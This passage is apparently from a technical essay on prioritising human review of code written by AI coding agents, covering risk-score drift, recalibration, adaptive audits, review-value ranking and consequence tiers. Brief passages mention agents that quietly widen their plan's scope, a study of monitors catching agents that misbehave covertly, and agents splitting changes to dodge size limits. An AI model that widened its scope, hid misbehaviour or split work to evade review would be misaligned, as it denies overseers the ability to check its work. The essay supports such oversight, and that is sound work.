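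Teams therefore need to track outcomes that occur more often and sooner than incidents. They can count defects found in the audit, releases rolled back while only a small share of users had them, tests that fail after merging, reverts, and follow-up fixes. Each of these measures misses something, as the opposite results for reverts and fixes of agents' work showed earlier. To test a measure, a team can count how many of the changes that caused past incidents it would have flagged within a week, and how many harmless changes it would also have flagged.

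Counting every later edit to the same code would be too broad because it would include minor follow-ups. Gurov read 40 lines from the 1% that his model rated most likely to need a small revision, excluding obvious cases such as debugging output. Developers had revised 22 of the 40 within a year, mostly to make minor changes such as renaming a label.

### Alarms based on inputs, scores and outcomes

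Audits and time-ordered tests take weeks, so a team also needs automatic alarms that can prompt an earlier check.

The quickest checks compare the features of new changes with those in the data used to fit the score. One common measure, the population stability index, divides a feature's values into bands and adds up (aₖ − bₖ) × ln(aₖ/bₖ), where bₖ is the share of changes in band k in the fitting data and aₖ is the share now. Suppose changes under 100 lines fall from 70% to 50% of the total, those from 100 to 300 lines stay at 20%, and longer ones rise from 10% to 30%. The index is then 0.07 + 0 + 0.22 = 0.29. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift.

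An alarm can also compare the scores themselves, for example the share of code changes that score above the threshold. Chitsazian and colleagues tested a third kind, which compares explanations of the scores. A separate program estimates how much each feature raised or lowered each score, and the alarm checks whether these contributions have shifted. This alarm doesn't need labels for the new code changes.

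If the model is fixed, though, a change's score and explanation depend only on the change's features. An alarm based on scores or explanations therefore can't detect that the same kind of change has become more dangerous, as happened when the settings-file edit began to break password resets.

| Alarm | Delay | False alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | None | Harmless new work, such as a large migration | Any rise in risk among changes that look the same |
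| Scores | None | A different mix of work that the model rates correctly | The same, and shifts in features that cancel out in the total |
| Explanations | None | New kinds of work, even if the model rates them correctly | Any rise in risk among changes that look the same |
| Outcomes | Days for audit findings, months for defects in use | Chance, better reporting, or more careful reviewers | Defects that nobody has found |

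Chitsazian and colleagues judged their alarms by how well they agreed with alarms that used labels. That agreement depended on which accuracy measure the label-based alarms monitored and on whether the researchers had rebalanced the data to contain more defects, so the results don't support one setting for every team.

For outcomes, they used the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up how far each new error rate lies above the average so far and triggers an alarm when this total rises a set amount above its lowest point. They also describe an earlier method that runs two models side by side, one stable and one fitted to recent data, and checks for growing disagreement between them.

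Label delay weakens all alarms based on outcomes. Suppose the scores of the unread changes merged in the past 90 days add up to 20 expected defects, but the true number is 35. If the team had found all 35, the difference would be clear. With only 28% discovered so far, as in the earlier example, the team would expect to know of about 5.6 defects and would know of about ten. Even if the scores were accurate, chance alone would produce ten or more about 6% of the time.

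Song and Minku, in *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, studied how the waiting time for labels affects estimates of a model's accuracy in 13 GitHub projects. Different waiting times usually changed the estimates only slightly, but sometimes by a lot. They rarely changed which model performed best. A team can therefore trust delayed labels more for choosing between two scores than for deciding whether either is good enough.

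### New thresholds and recalibration

The easiest repair is to change the threshold, which requires no new model and can take effect the same day. A team that always reads the 40 changes with the highest risk scores doesn't need this repair, because its effective threshold already adjusts to the scores in the queue.

Hesamolhokama and colleagues started every project at a threshold of 0.5. After the first 300 predictions, they adjusted it every 150 commits to get the best results on the available labels. The final thresholds ranged from 0.251 for Hive, a data warehouse, to 0.748 for Flink, a system for processing data streams. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have flagged too much in some projects and too little in others.

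Recalibration is the next step up. The team keeps the ranking and corrects the probabilities with a small second model. Platt scaling, a standard method, converts each score p into its log-odds, q = ln[p/(1 − p)], and replaces the score with

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(aq + b)).

The team fits a and b to recent labelled changes that it did not use to fit the original model. As long as a is positive, the changes stay in the same order. In the earlier example, where defects rose from 1% to 3% of changes and nothing else shifted, the exact correction is a = 1 and b = ln 3.06 = 1.12.

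Temperature scaling is simpler but less suited to this problem. It divides q by a single number T, without adding a constant. Raising a score of 2% to the correct 5.9% requires a T of 1.4, but raising a score of 10% to the correct 25% requires a T of 2.0, so no single T works for both.

Shahini, Bartel and Pohl applied both methods to three defect predictors in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025). They measured the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping changes by score and averaging the gap between predicted and observed defect rates across the groups.

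| Predictor | Error on OpenStack | Error on Qt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT, a neural network | 35% | 33% |
| CodeBERT4JIT, a language model for code | 12% | 8% |
| LApredict, a logistic regression on added lines | 9% | 3% |

Only 8% of the Qt commits were defective, so most of DeepJIT's error there must be overstated risk. Platt scaling reduced the error considerably for the two neural models but had little effect on LApredict, which had less error to correct. Temperature scaling gave uneven results. Shahini and colleagues were correcting the models' own miscalibration, not drift after an agent update, so their results show that the method can work but not how well it corrects drift.

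An audit sample can supply the labels. Six defects are too few to estimate both a and b, but a team can keep a = 1 and choose b so that the total number of predicted defects matches the audit's estimate. It can also choose a separate b for each agent version. This keeps the order within each version but moves code changes from a riskier version up the combined list.

### Retraining and online learning

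If the ranking itself has failed, the team has to refit the model. It can choose how much history to include by comparing windows of, say, three, six and twelve months in time-ordered tests. McIntosh and Kamei advised three months for fast-moving projects, but slower ones did slightly better with more history. Zhao and Chen cite an earlier study in which updating the model improved results for most, but not all, of seven projects.

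Before switching, the team can run the new model alongside the old one without acting on the new scores, and compare both models on the same audited changes. The team should also apply the audit weights 1/πᵢ when refitting, so that the few low-score changes that reviewers read represent the many they didn't.

Online learning updates the model whenever new labels arrive instead of at set intervals. Each update can take very little computation. Sahar and colleagues store the code of past commits in a search index and rate a new commit by the labels of the most similar old ones. They update the predictor just by adding another labelled commit to the index. On ten projects, this method was up to 112 times faster than the more complex methods they compared it with, at similar accuracy.

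Hesamolhokama and colleagues' KG-Commit uses a knowledge graph, a network of labelled links between items including files, parts of the code, commits, authors and terms from commit messages. When a commit arrives, the system updates only the affected part of the graph. It then estimates the commit's risk partly from the defect labels of connected commits, so a newly found defect can affect the next prediction without a refit.

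The graph can also represent context that a change does not contain. The researchers give the example of a commit that moves a file to another folder without editing it. The commit looks harmless, but another file still refers to the old location, so the program no longer builds.

In the online test of KG-Commit, each prediction used only information available at that point, and labels arrived after a delay. The first 5% of each project's history served as starting data. KG-Commit reached an average AUC of 0.809, compared with 0.792 for JITLine, the best existing method in the test, and 0.716 for logistic regression. The AUC lead over JITLine could be due to chance (p = 0.067). A reviewer who read commits in KG-Commit's recommended order until reaching 20% of all changed lines would find 65.3% of the defective commits, compared with 63.3% for JITLine. Updating the graph took about 1.3 seconds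 per commit on an ordinary processor, fast enough for a team with thousands of changes a day.

In the table of testing methods, continual refitting by itself appears to raise the AUC by 0.01 for logistic regression and 0.02 for boosted trees, and to lower it by about 0.03 for the one-feature model. A model fitted once needs a long history before its test can begin, so the tests cover different commits and these figures are only a rough guide.

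How often to refit depends on the size of the project. KG-Commit refits some of its parts every 200 commits. In a sensitivity test on a simpler version, refitting every 25 commits made little difference to most projects but clearly improved results in the three smallest. In the smallest, the coordination service ZooKeeper, 200 commits are nearly a quarter of the history.

Review can provide labels sooner, because a developer who inspects a flagged change can label it almost at once. Song, Minku and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* that earlier experiments assumed nobody inspects flagged changes, so a change was labelled only when a defect surfaced or the waiting time ended. In experiments on 14 GitHub projects, using the early labels from inspection made predictions significantly more accurate, provided that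 people inspected enough changes and judged them well. Inspecting only the changes that the model was most confident were defective saved about half the effort, with similar accuracy.

These early labels cover only the changes that the model already rates as high-risk, and the other changes have no labels yet. Without an audit, faster learning would mostly add evidence about defects that the score can already detect.

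### The first weeks after an agent update

None of the repairs that depend on labels works well right after a vendor replaces the model behind an agent. Suppose a team's agents open 200 changes a day, 5% of them defective, and the vendor replaced the model two weeks ago. The agents have since opened 2,000 changes, about 100 of them defective. If half of the remaining defects surface every 90 days, the team knows of about five.

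Refitting on the last three months would not help much. The data would contain about 175 known defects from the old version and five from the new one, so the new score would mostly describe an agent that the team no longer uses. It could even be worse than the old score. If the team treats every change without a known defect as sound, the new version appears to have a defect rate of 0.25%, compared with 1.6% for the old one. A model that recognises the new version's style would then rate its work as about six times safer, only because that work is recent.

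Waiting 90 days before labelling any change sound creates the opposite error in an online learner. Defects enter the data as soon as somebody finds them, but sound changes enter only after the wait, so every labelled example from the new version is defective for the first 90 days. Both errors come from the labelling rules, regardless of how good the new version is.

A random audit of the new version's changes is the quickest way to get usable labels. If reviewers spend a day checking 40 changes and find no defects, the defect rate is probably below about 7%. Forty changes are far too few to train a new risk model, but enough to notice if a quarter of the changes are bad. The team can also keep the old version working on a random share of tasks for a few weeks, so that both versions get comparable work and the same reviewers.

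Data from other projects may also help. Sahar and colleagues cite a study in which models fitted to several projects together did better than models fitted to one project's history. A team could similarly borrow labelled changes from teams that adopted the same agent version earlier, but the study was of human commits.

### Adaptive audits

If a team audits all low-score changes at the same rate, most of its reviews go to the most common kind of work. The team can instead group the changes, for example by agent version and type of task, and move reviews towards the groups where it finds defects. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who must learn which slot machine pays best while playing.

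Thompson sampling is one solution. The team keeps a probability distribution over each group's possible defect rates. A group whose reviews have found d defective and s sound changes has a Beta(1 + d, 1 + s) distribution, which starts wide and narrows as reviews accumulate. For every audit slot, the computer draws one random rate from each group's distribution and picks a change from the group with the highest draw. The reviewer's finding then updates that group's distribution. The numbers below are invented.

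| Group | Reviewed so far | Defective | Average of the distribution | Chance of getting the next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 20 | 2 | 13.6% | 54% |
| Database changes | 5 | 0 | 14.3% | 45% |
| Text corrections | 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.4% |

Database changes get many reviews because the five done so far, which found no defects, are too few to rule out a high defect rate. With eight audit reviews a day, the team would review a text correction only about once every seven weeks.

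That is efficient only while the groups stay the same, because the method can detect a change in a group only by sampling it. If an agent update raised the defect rate of text corrections to 10%, reviewers would need to read ten on average to find a defective one, which would take more than a year at that pace. If the team guaranteed each group at least one review a day, finding one would take about two working weeks.

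A minimum rate also keeps the weighting formula usable. If the audit selects only one change in 1,000 from some group, each defect found there makes the estimated total jump by 1,000. When a team knows that an agent has changed, it should also start a new group for the new version, or at least give the older results less weight.

Delayed labels cause little trouble if the method learns from reviewers' findings, which arrive within a day or two. They matter much more if it learns from reverts or incidents, because until the first results come in, the team allocates reviews using estimates that are months old. A method that always chooses the group with the highest estimate could send every review to the same group for the whole delay. Thompson sampling spreads reviews more widely because its choices are partly random.

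The team must also not count changes as sound while their results are pending. Suppose a new agent version has produced 50 changes, five of them defective, and after 30 days somebody has found one of the defects. Counting the other 49 as sound gives a defect rate of 2%, and the method would soon treat the new version like text corrections and almost stop reviewing its work. If the team leaves out each of the 49 until a reviewer has read it or the waiting time has passed, the distribution stays wide and the new version keeps getting reviews.

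## Should reviewers take the riskiest change or the one where review helps most?

Even an accurate risk score estimates only how likely a change is to be defective. Suppose an agent rewrites the program that schedules a company's overnight jobs, and the change has a 30% chance of containing a timing fault. If reviewers almost never notice such faults by reading, two hours reviewing this change may prevent less harm than half an hour reviewing a safer one.

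### Harm prevented per hour

In the allocation problem, reading a change reduced its expected harm by p × c × L, where p is the chance of a defect, c the chance that a reviewer catches it and L the loss if it escapes. A reviewer can notice a defect and still fail to get it corrected, so this section replaces c with d, the chance that review finds the defect and either gets it fixed or stops the merge.

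Review then prevents an expected loss of p × d × L. Dividing this by t, the review time in hours, gives the review value:

V = p × d × L / t.

The table compares the scheduler change with a short change to the rules on who may open a customer's invoices. The numbers are invented, and losses are in thousands of dollars.

| | Job scheduler | Invoice permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect, p | 0.30 | 0.05 |
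| Chance that review finds and fixes it, d | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Loss if it escapes, L | 10 | 20 |
| Review time in hours, t | 2 | 0.5 |
| Review value per hour, V | 0.15 | 1.20 |

The scheduler change is six times as likely to be defective as the invoice change, so a risk ranking puts it first. A value ranking puts the invoice change first because each hour spent reviewing it prevents eight times as much expected loss. In the two hours it takes to review the scheduler change, a reviewer could read four changes like the invoice one and prevent an expected loss of $2,400 instead of $300.

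Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) applied the same reasoning to medicine in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. Their algorithm for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had an error rate of about 4%, compared with about 5.5% for doctors. It made no errors on roughly 40% of the cases and many on a few others. When the researchers left some cases to the algorithm and gave the doctors' freed time to the rest, the error rate was about 3.5%, lower than when the algorithm handled every photograph.

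Raghu and colleagues ranked cases by the difference between the expected human error and the algorithm's error, rather than by the algorithm's error alone. In code review, if a change has a defect with probability p and a reviewer would fix it with probability d, the expected error is p without review and p × (1 − d) with it, so the difference is p × d. Raghu and colleagues also let the human error depend on how much effort a case receives, which matters for code too. If the first 15 minutes on a change give a 30% chance of fixing its defect and another 45 minutes raise that to 50%, the first 15 minutes prevent 4.5 times as much harm per hour as the next 45. A light review of several changes may therefore be better than a deep review of one.

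Reviewing changes in order of V isn't always the best use of a fixed number of hours. With two hours left, a reviewer might choose between a half-hour review that prevents a loss of 0.6 and a two-hour review that prevents a loss of 2.0. The shorter review has the higher V, but doing it first leaves too little time for the longer one. Finding the exact best set of reviews is a knapsack problem. When each review takes a small part of the day, sorting by V comes close to the best set, because the shortfall is less than the benefit of reviewing the first change that doesn't fit.

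*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an early method of this kind by Aman. The method selects the set of files with the highest total estimated bug-proneness within a limit on review effort, so it uses p and t but treats all defects as equally harmful and equally easy to find. Another method in the same survey traces which of a project's deliverables a change could affect, which helps to estimate L.

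Reviewers already use both approaches informally. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 40% of the 616 developers who answered questions about managing their attention said they sort their queue by importance or by where they can add most value, and 36% said they assess risk to decide how closely to read. Respondents did not clearly rate either strategy as more helpful, and the survey did not measure how many defects either one caught.

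### An experiment with wrong answers

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two rankings directly in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, though on answers to questions instead of code. They made 720 answers from facts in two public data sets, one of financial tables and text and the other of scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, each in one of five ways. A reviewer could check 144 answers, or 20%.

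Their formula multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by its fixability and its impact, then divides by the cost of review. Fixability is a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly the evidence shows what to correct and how. The researchers assigned fixability and impact to each kind of error themselves and gave every review the same cost. The risk ranking and the value ranking started from the same risk score, but the value ranking also used a guess at the kind of error, based on cues in the answer.

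No people took part. A program "repaired" a wrong answer if the ranking had selected it and a fixed set of rules could derive the correction from the data. The table shows averages over 32 runs, where lower is better.

| Measure | Risk ranking | Value ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers left unreviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Share of wrong answers left after repairs | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Share of total impact in unreviewed wrong answers | 0.549 | 0.668 |

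The risk ranking and the value ranking tied on wrong answers reviewed, because both used almost every review on a wrong answer. With 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers, any ranking would leave at least 60% of them unreviewed. The value ranking selected more repairable answers, about 102 compared with 43 for the risk ranking, but the risk ranking left less of the severe error unreviewed.

One run shows where the value ranking sent its reviews.

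| Kind of error | Fixability × impact | Repairable under the rules | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 × 1 = 1.00 | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 × 2 = 0.84 | 32 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 | 0 of 120 | 45 of 120 |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

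It found nearly all the wrong numbers, which are easy to correct but have the lowest impact, and none of the distorted scopes.

None of the three measures combines impact with repair, as d × L does, but the published figures are enough to compare the value and risk rankings on that basis. Every repairable error had an impact of 1 or 2, so the value ranking's 102 repairs removed at least 102 units of impact, while the risk ranking's 43 removed at most 86. Under the benchmark's rules, the value ranking therefore prevented more harm, even though it left more severe errors unread.

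That advantage is partly built in. Park and colleagues gave low fixability scores to the kinds of error their rules could not repair, so a ranking based on those scores was likely to select repairable answers. The results also depend on the scores being roughly right. When they raised both components of fixability by 0.2, the share left after repairs rose to 0.888, slightly worse than the risk ranking's 0.881. If the components are capped at 1, this increase lifts wrong conclusions from 0.60 to 1.26 in the value ranking, above wrong numbers at 1.00. Reviews then go to severe errors that the rules cannot repair. When the components changed randomly by up to 0.2, the value ranking still won in 94.3% of trials.

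Two rankings can find equally many defective items and still prevent different amounts of harm. That finding carries over to code, but the size of the difference does not, because the errors were artificial, half the answers were wrong, and all reviews were treated as equal effort. At a more realistic error rate of 5%, the value ranking's advantage after repairs shrank to 0.551 against 0.632. A code reviewer can also block a change without knowing how to correct it, which the repair measure counts as a failure. This matters most for serious design errors, whose d would be higher in code review than the fixability scores suggest.

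### Reviewing before it is too late

Review can prevent harm only if the reviewer has the power to stop the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends placing human checkpoints where the evidence shows that intervention can still change the outcome. If an action becomes irreversible at deployment, a checkpoint afterwards can only document the result. If an agent's failures begin when it quietly widens the scope of its plan, they are harder to correct when review waits for the finished code.

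In the formula, d is close to zero when a review comes too late, no matter how likely the defect is or how good the reviewer is. It is also close to zero if the agent can carry on while a question is pending, or if the question goes to somebody who can't reject the work. Jarmak therefore asks that every case sent to a person have a named owner and come with evidence, a choice of verdicts, a record of what has paused, and a condition for resuming.

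Jarmak grades the evidence behind each recommendation, and the support here is modest. The only strong evidence for sending selected cases to people is a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues. At a false-positive rate of 1%, selective escalation raised the share of covert misbehaviour that monitors detected by about 15% compared with spreading oversight over everything. The study tested agents that misbehave secretly, not ordinary code review. Jarmak lists four sources on where to place checkpoints, but they support only the direction of the claim and none is rated strong.

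A false-positive rate of 1% can still fill the queue, because it produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Jarmak therefore advises that, before adopting a rate, teams convert it into the number of cases they expect humans to review. Jarmak also warns against hiding consequence, reversibility and the quality of evidence in a single unexplained score. A team that uses V can follow this advice by showing reviewers p, d, L and t separately, so they can correct an obvious mistake in any of them.

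### When rough estimates are good enough

The main objection to ranking by value is that it replaces one uncertain number with four. A team that can't keep p accurate may be no better at estimating d and L, and an error in any factor carries through to V.

In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) tested a version of this trade-off on five randomised trials, which covered grants to very poor households in India, job training, licorice for sore throats, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller school classes. For each trial, they compared treating the people whose predicted outcomes were worst with treating those whose predicted benefit was largest.

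With the data the trials provided, choosing by predicted benefit was significantly better than choosing by risk only in the class-size trial. In most of the others, a model could not predict from the data who would benefit. To imitate a good model, Sharma and Wilder then added information about the real outcomes to the benefit ranking, which no policymaker would have. With this information, the benefit ranking produced a significantly larger total benefit than the risk ranking in all five trials, and it did at least as well even when they deliberately biased the estimates severely.

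In code review, the untreated outcome is the expected loss p × L, and the benefit of treatment is p × d × L. The trials therefore support the objection as it applies to d. A team that can't tell where reviewers are effective gains nothing by inventing a separate d for each change, but it can still use L and t, which the comparison did not include.

The order of the two example changes is quite robust to such errors.

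| What differs from the first estimate | V, job scheduler | V, invoice permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Review fixes only 10% of invoice defects | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| An escaped invoice defect costs 10 instead of 20 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Both of these | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Review fixes 80% of scheduler faults | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The order stays the same even if the estimate of d for the invoice change is six times too high. The first change becomes an equal or better choice only if L is also wrong, or if the estimate for the scheduler is wrong by a factor of eight.

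A simple model gives a more general answer. Suppose reviewers can read 20% of the changes, and every change takes equally long to read. Suppose also that p and d × L vary independently across changes, each following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with two thirds of the values of p within a factor of three of the typical value. The table shows how much of the preventable harm reviewers would catch, first if d × L varies as widely as p, then if two thirds of its values lie within a factor of 1.5 of the typical value.

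| Ranking | d × L varies by a factor of 3 | d × L varies by a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value, with exact estimates | 76% | 63% |
| Value, with d × L typically wrong by a factor of 2 | 72% | 57% |
| Value, with d × L typically wrong by a factor of 3 | 67% | 50% |
| Value, with d × L typically wrong by a factor of 10 | 51% | 38% |
| Risk, with p known exactly | 60% | 60% |

In the first case, a rough value ranking beats a perfect risk ranking as long as the typical error in d × L stays below a factor of about 4.7. In the second, the limit is about 1.5. If s and m are the standard deviations of ln p and ln(d × L), and e is that of the error in ln(d × L), the value ranking wins when

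e < m√(1 + m²/s²).

A team with one product and similar changes can therefore rank changes by risk alone, but a team whose agents edit both internal reports and payment code should use at least a rough estimate of L.

When the risk score fails completely in the model's first case, ranking changes by estimates of d × L still catches 47% of the preventable harm, even though those estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three. Random choice catches 20%. Multiplying the estimates by the failed score lowers the result to 42%, so the team should leave the score out.

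These figures assume that errors in the estimates are unrelated to the changes' true values. Errors that affect every change equally don't alter the order; if every estimate of L is double the true value, for example, every V doubles. A systematic error in one group is much worse, as the shifted fixability scores in Park and colleagues' test show.

### Getting the estimates

The most direct way to estimate d is to plant known defects in copies of ordinary changes, send the copies through normal review, and count how many defects the reviewers stop. If they stop 24 of 40 planted defects in permission rules, the estimate of d is 0.60, with a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.74. That is accurate to well within a factor of two, provided the planted defects resemble real ones. The team also needs to ensure that no planted defect can be merged.

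The estimate of how much review helps should concern the defects that would cause the loss. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a finding that 75% of the defects found in code review are of kinds that tests often miss. It also cites studies in which reviewers mainly raised maintainability problems. Reviewers who are good at spotting confusing code may still be poor at spotting faults that cause outages.

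Suppose a change has a 20% chance of causing a maintenance problem with a loss of 1, which review fixes 70% of the time. It also has a 2% chance of causing an outage with a loss of 50, which review prevents 10% of the time. Review then prevents an expected loss of 0.20 × 0.70 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.10 × 50 = 0.24. A team that multiplied the total chance of a defect by the average d and the average L would get 0.77, more than three times the correct figure, because it would apply reviewers' success with small problems to the large one.

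A team can estimate L from the cost of past incidents in each system, or from a fixed class based on what a change there could damage. It can estimate t from records of earlier reviews and the size of the change, but the estimate needs to include work after the first reading. Bhati cites a Google figure that authors actively spend about 60 minutes on an average change between sending it for review and submitting it. Size can also mislead. When Dao and colleagues read cases where their predictor had underestimated the effort, they found small pull requests that looked safe but stalled because the agent could not handle subjective feedback.

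These estimates can drift as well. L rises when a page goes from 100 customers to 100,000. d falls when an agent's mistakes become harder to notice or reviewers become hurried. In *Level Up!*, 40% of respondents said that subtly incorrect code had become more common since AI-assisted writing arrived, and 26% said less common. Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common according to 47%, and less common according to 19%. A team should therefore repeat the test with planted defects after an agent update, just as it repeats the audit of p.

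### Making a change easier to check

Reviewers can influence d and t. Large changes are a particular problem because a risk score tends to rate them highly, they take longer to read, and reviewers catch less in them. *Does Order Matter?* cites studies that associate larger pull requests with less effective review and find that attention drops in the later parts of a change. In *Level Up!*, 47% of respondents said that the pull requests they reviewed were too large at least half the time.

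Suppose 80% of the scheduler change's risk lies in one file that decides the order of jobs, and the rest of the change only renames things. If the agent submits that file separately, it has a p of 0.24 and takes half an hour to review. With d still at 0.10, its V is 0.48, compared with 0.15 for the original change. If the reviewer concentrates better on the shorter change and d rises to 0.30, V becomes 1.44, which is higher than for the invoice change. The renaming has a V of only 0.04, so its review can wait.

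Splitting helps less when risk is spread evenly. Four parts, each with a quarter of the risk and reading time, each have the same V as the whole. So an agent can't evade a value ranking by splitting its work, though it could evade a 300-line limit that way. But if the reviewer needs another ten minutes to understand each part's context, V falls by a quarter. Splitting may also make it harder to see a defect that arises only when the parts work together.

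Better evidence can help more than splitting. Jarmak suggests asking what would prove each important claim wrong. For a change to permissions, the evidence could be a table of users and forbidden actions, with a test for each combination. For a database migration, it could be a rehearsal in both directions on realistic data. For code that retries failed requests, it could be a test that advances a simulated clock through failure and recovery.

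Suppose the agent must supply a test that replays overnight jobs in many different orders. If the results let reviewers find half of the timing faults in half an hour, V rises from 0.15 to 3.0. It would be better still for the agent to run the test and fix the faults it finds before asking for review. If this removes 80% of the faults and the rest are as hard to notice as before, p falls to 0.06 and V to 0.12, even if reading takes only half an hour. The change is safer despite the low V, because the expected loss from merging it unread has fallen from $3,000 to $600, while two hours of reading would have reduced it only to $2,700. V is useful for deciding what to read next, but raising it is not a goal in itself.

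Developers favour this kind of preparation. When respondents to *Level Up!* chose the two most helpful of 14 strategies that did not depend on AI review, the most common choices were a self-review step before submission (27%) and more information about the author's intent (26%). Rejecting changes above a certain size got 11%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, based on a survey of 239 practitioners, argues that projects should make evidence, ownership and risk visible before a generated change takes up anyone's attention. Both surveys record opinions, so the effect on escaped defects is unknown.

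Experiments outside software offer some support. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI output when checking it took less effort or mistakes mattered more. In another study, with 199 participants, steps that forced people to think before accepting an AI's answer reduced this overreliance, while explanations did not. Participants most disliked the steps that worked best. A team could ask reviewers of the invoice change to name a user who should still be refused access and the test that proves that user is refused. Answering takes extra time, so the step is worthwhile only if d rises by a larger proportion than t.

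Evidence can also lower d, because reviewers tend to approve a change quickly when a test passes, even if the test doesn't cover the main risk. A team that plants defects to measure the effect of new evidence should therefore include some that the tests can't detect.

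## What can set the depth of review when scores for single changes are not trusted?

Ranking changes by review value requires an estimate of p for each change, and a team loses that estimate when its risk score drifts. The team still knows what a change could damage, and it can measure how often recent work from the same agent was defective. Rules based on this knowledge treat all changes in a class alike. They are cruder than a good score, but anyone can check why a change got the review it did.

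### Tiers based on possible damage

A consequence tier groups changes by what they could damage and how easily the team could undo it. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) summarises one such framework, by Hartwig Grabowski. In his framework, changes to public interfaces, or to rules the whole system depends on, need a person's approval before merging. Additions can go ahead while review happens separately. Internal restructuring that is easy to reverse needs no human approval.

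The company with the password-reset page might write its tiers like this.

| Tier | Changes | Review |
|---|---|---|
| High | Login and payment code, new permissions, changes to stored customer data, anything a revert can't undo | Deep review by a named group before merging |
| Middle | New features that engineers can switch off | Light review within two working days, before or after merging |
| Low | Wording, internal tools, renaming | Automatic checks and the random audit |

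A program can assign most changes to a review tier. The simplest trigger is the file path. For example, GitHub has a rule that requires extra reviewers for any change under chosen folders, such as `auth/`. Other triggers depend on what the change does, wherever the file is. One might match any edit to a database's structure, and another any line that gives a user or program new access. Irreversible actions need their own trigger because reverting the code won't restore deleted records or recall a sent email. If several triggers match, the strictest tier applies.

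Tiers stay useful longer than a fitted score because they depend on L, the loss from an escaped defect, and leave out p, the chance of a defect. Even if a new agent version makes three times as many mistakes, deleting customer records is still worse than misspelling a label. The team can set up tiers without defect labels, so label delay and selective labels can't distort them. Leaving out p makes review less effective, but in the simple model of review value, choosing changes by rough estimates of d × L alone still prevented more than twice as much harm as choosing at random.

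Whoever writes a change shouldn't choose its review tier. Benjamin Stark describes a policy at Ona, a developer-tools company, that bars engineers from classifying their own changes as low-risk. Ona wrote the policy after spending two weeks tracking pull requests that human reviewers approved without adding anything else. These were typically small, passed their tests and avoided infrastructure and sensitive areas. But a reviewer who only approves may have found nothing wrong or may not have looked closely, so a low-risk tier based on such pull requests can include changes with problems that reviewers tend to miss.

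### How tiers fail

Path lists go out of date. If engineers move the login code from `auth/` to `services/identity/`, the old rule protects an empty folder, and changes to the login code merge as ordinary work without an error message. Agents can make this more frequent because they are often asked to reorganise code. A team can add an automatic test that fails when a protected path matches no files, and put every new folder in the high tier until somebody classifies it.

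Changes to ordinary files can also do serious harm. The one-line edit to `RESET_LIMIT` broke every password reset, but a path list would probably have classed it as a routine setting. Buenahora gives a real example from the software company Tealium, where week-long load tests showed that a library upgrade had halved performance. The same guide suggests that upgrades that change only a version number can rely on the existing tests. Tealium's upgrade was to a new major version, and only an unusually long test revealed the fault.

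Restructuring has a similar weakness. It seems safe only because the author claims that it doesn't change what the program does, and a mistake in restructuring makes that claim false. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, one respondent no longer reviewed broad generated refactors in a single pass. More generally, 119 respondents wanted safeguards before they would start reviewing, such as a human explanation, disclosure of what AI had written, or a clear owner.

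The meaning of a rule can also change while its wording stays the same. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that approvals by its AI reviewer can count towards the number a repository requires. If an administrator turns on this option, which is off by default, "one approval required" no longer guarantees that a person has read the change, so the rule for a high tier has to name the people or group whose approval counts.

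Finally, high tiers tend to grow, because every incident is a reason to add a path and nobody has an equally strong reason to remove one. Reviewers can read 40 of the 200 changes on the example day. If the high tier covers 12% of the changes, they receive 24 and can read them all. If it covers 40%, they receive 80 and can't use the tier to choose which 40 to read.

A team can test its tiers by checking which tier the changes behind last year's incidents fall into. Suppose 18 of 30 incidents (60%) came from the high tier, which held 12% of changes. The high tier's incident rate would be (60/12) ÷ (40/88), or 11 times that of the other changes, which is close to the ratio in Meta's illustration of its risk score. The team should also read the other 12 incidents for a common trigger. As with risk scores, the tier may look less useful than it is because earlier review prevented some incidents.

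### Size and missing documentation

A team can send a change to a person whenever the change meets a simple rule. Buenahora reports that Tealium labels any pull request that has more than 1,000 lines, touches a file with no tests or changes a database's structure. Authors can clear a label by fixing the problem, for example by splitting the pull request or adding tests.

A team can set size limits without a fitted model, but reviewers tend to miss more in large changes. Buenahora cites a study by SmartBear, which sells development tools, of 2,500 reviews at Cisco. It found that reviewers caught far fewer defects once they read more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting. A reviewer is therefore likely to miss more in a 1,000-line change, and it may be better to have the agent split it first. To stop agents from splitting changes to avoid review, the team can apply the limit to the total size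 of all changes from one task.

*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) tested whether a missing documentation update is another useful warning sign. The paper uses "documentation drift" to mean that a pull request changes code without changing any documentation file, such as a README or a changelog. This kind of drift, which is unrelated to drift in a risk score, occurred in 63.2% of 29,669 pull requests by five agents.

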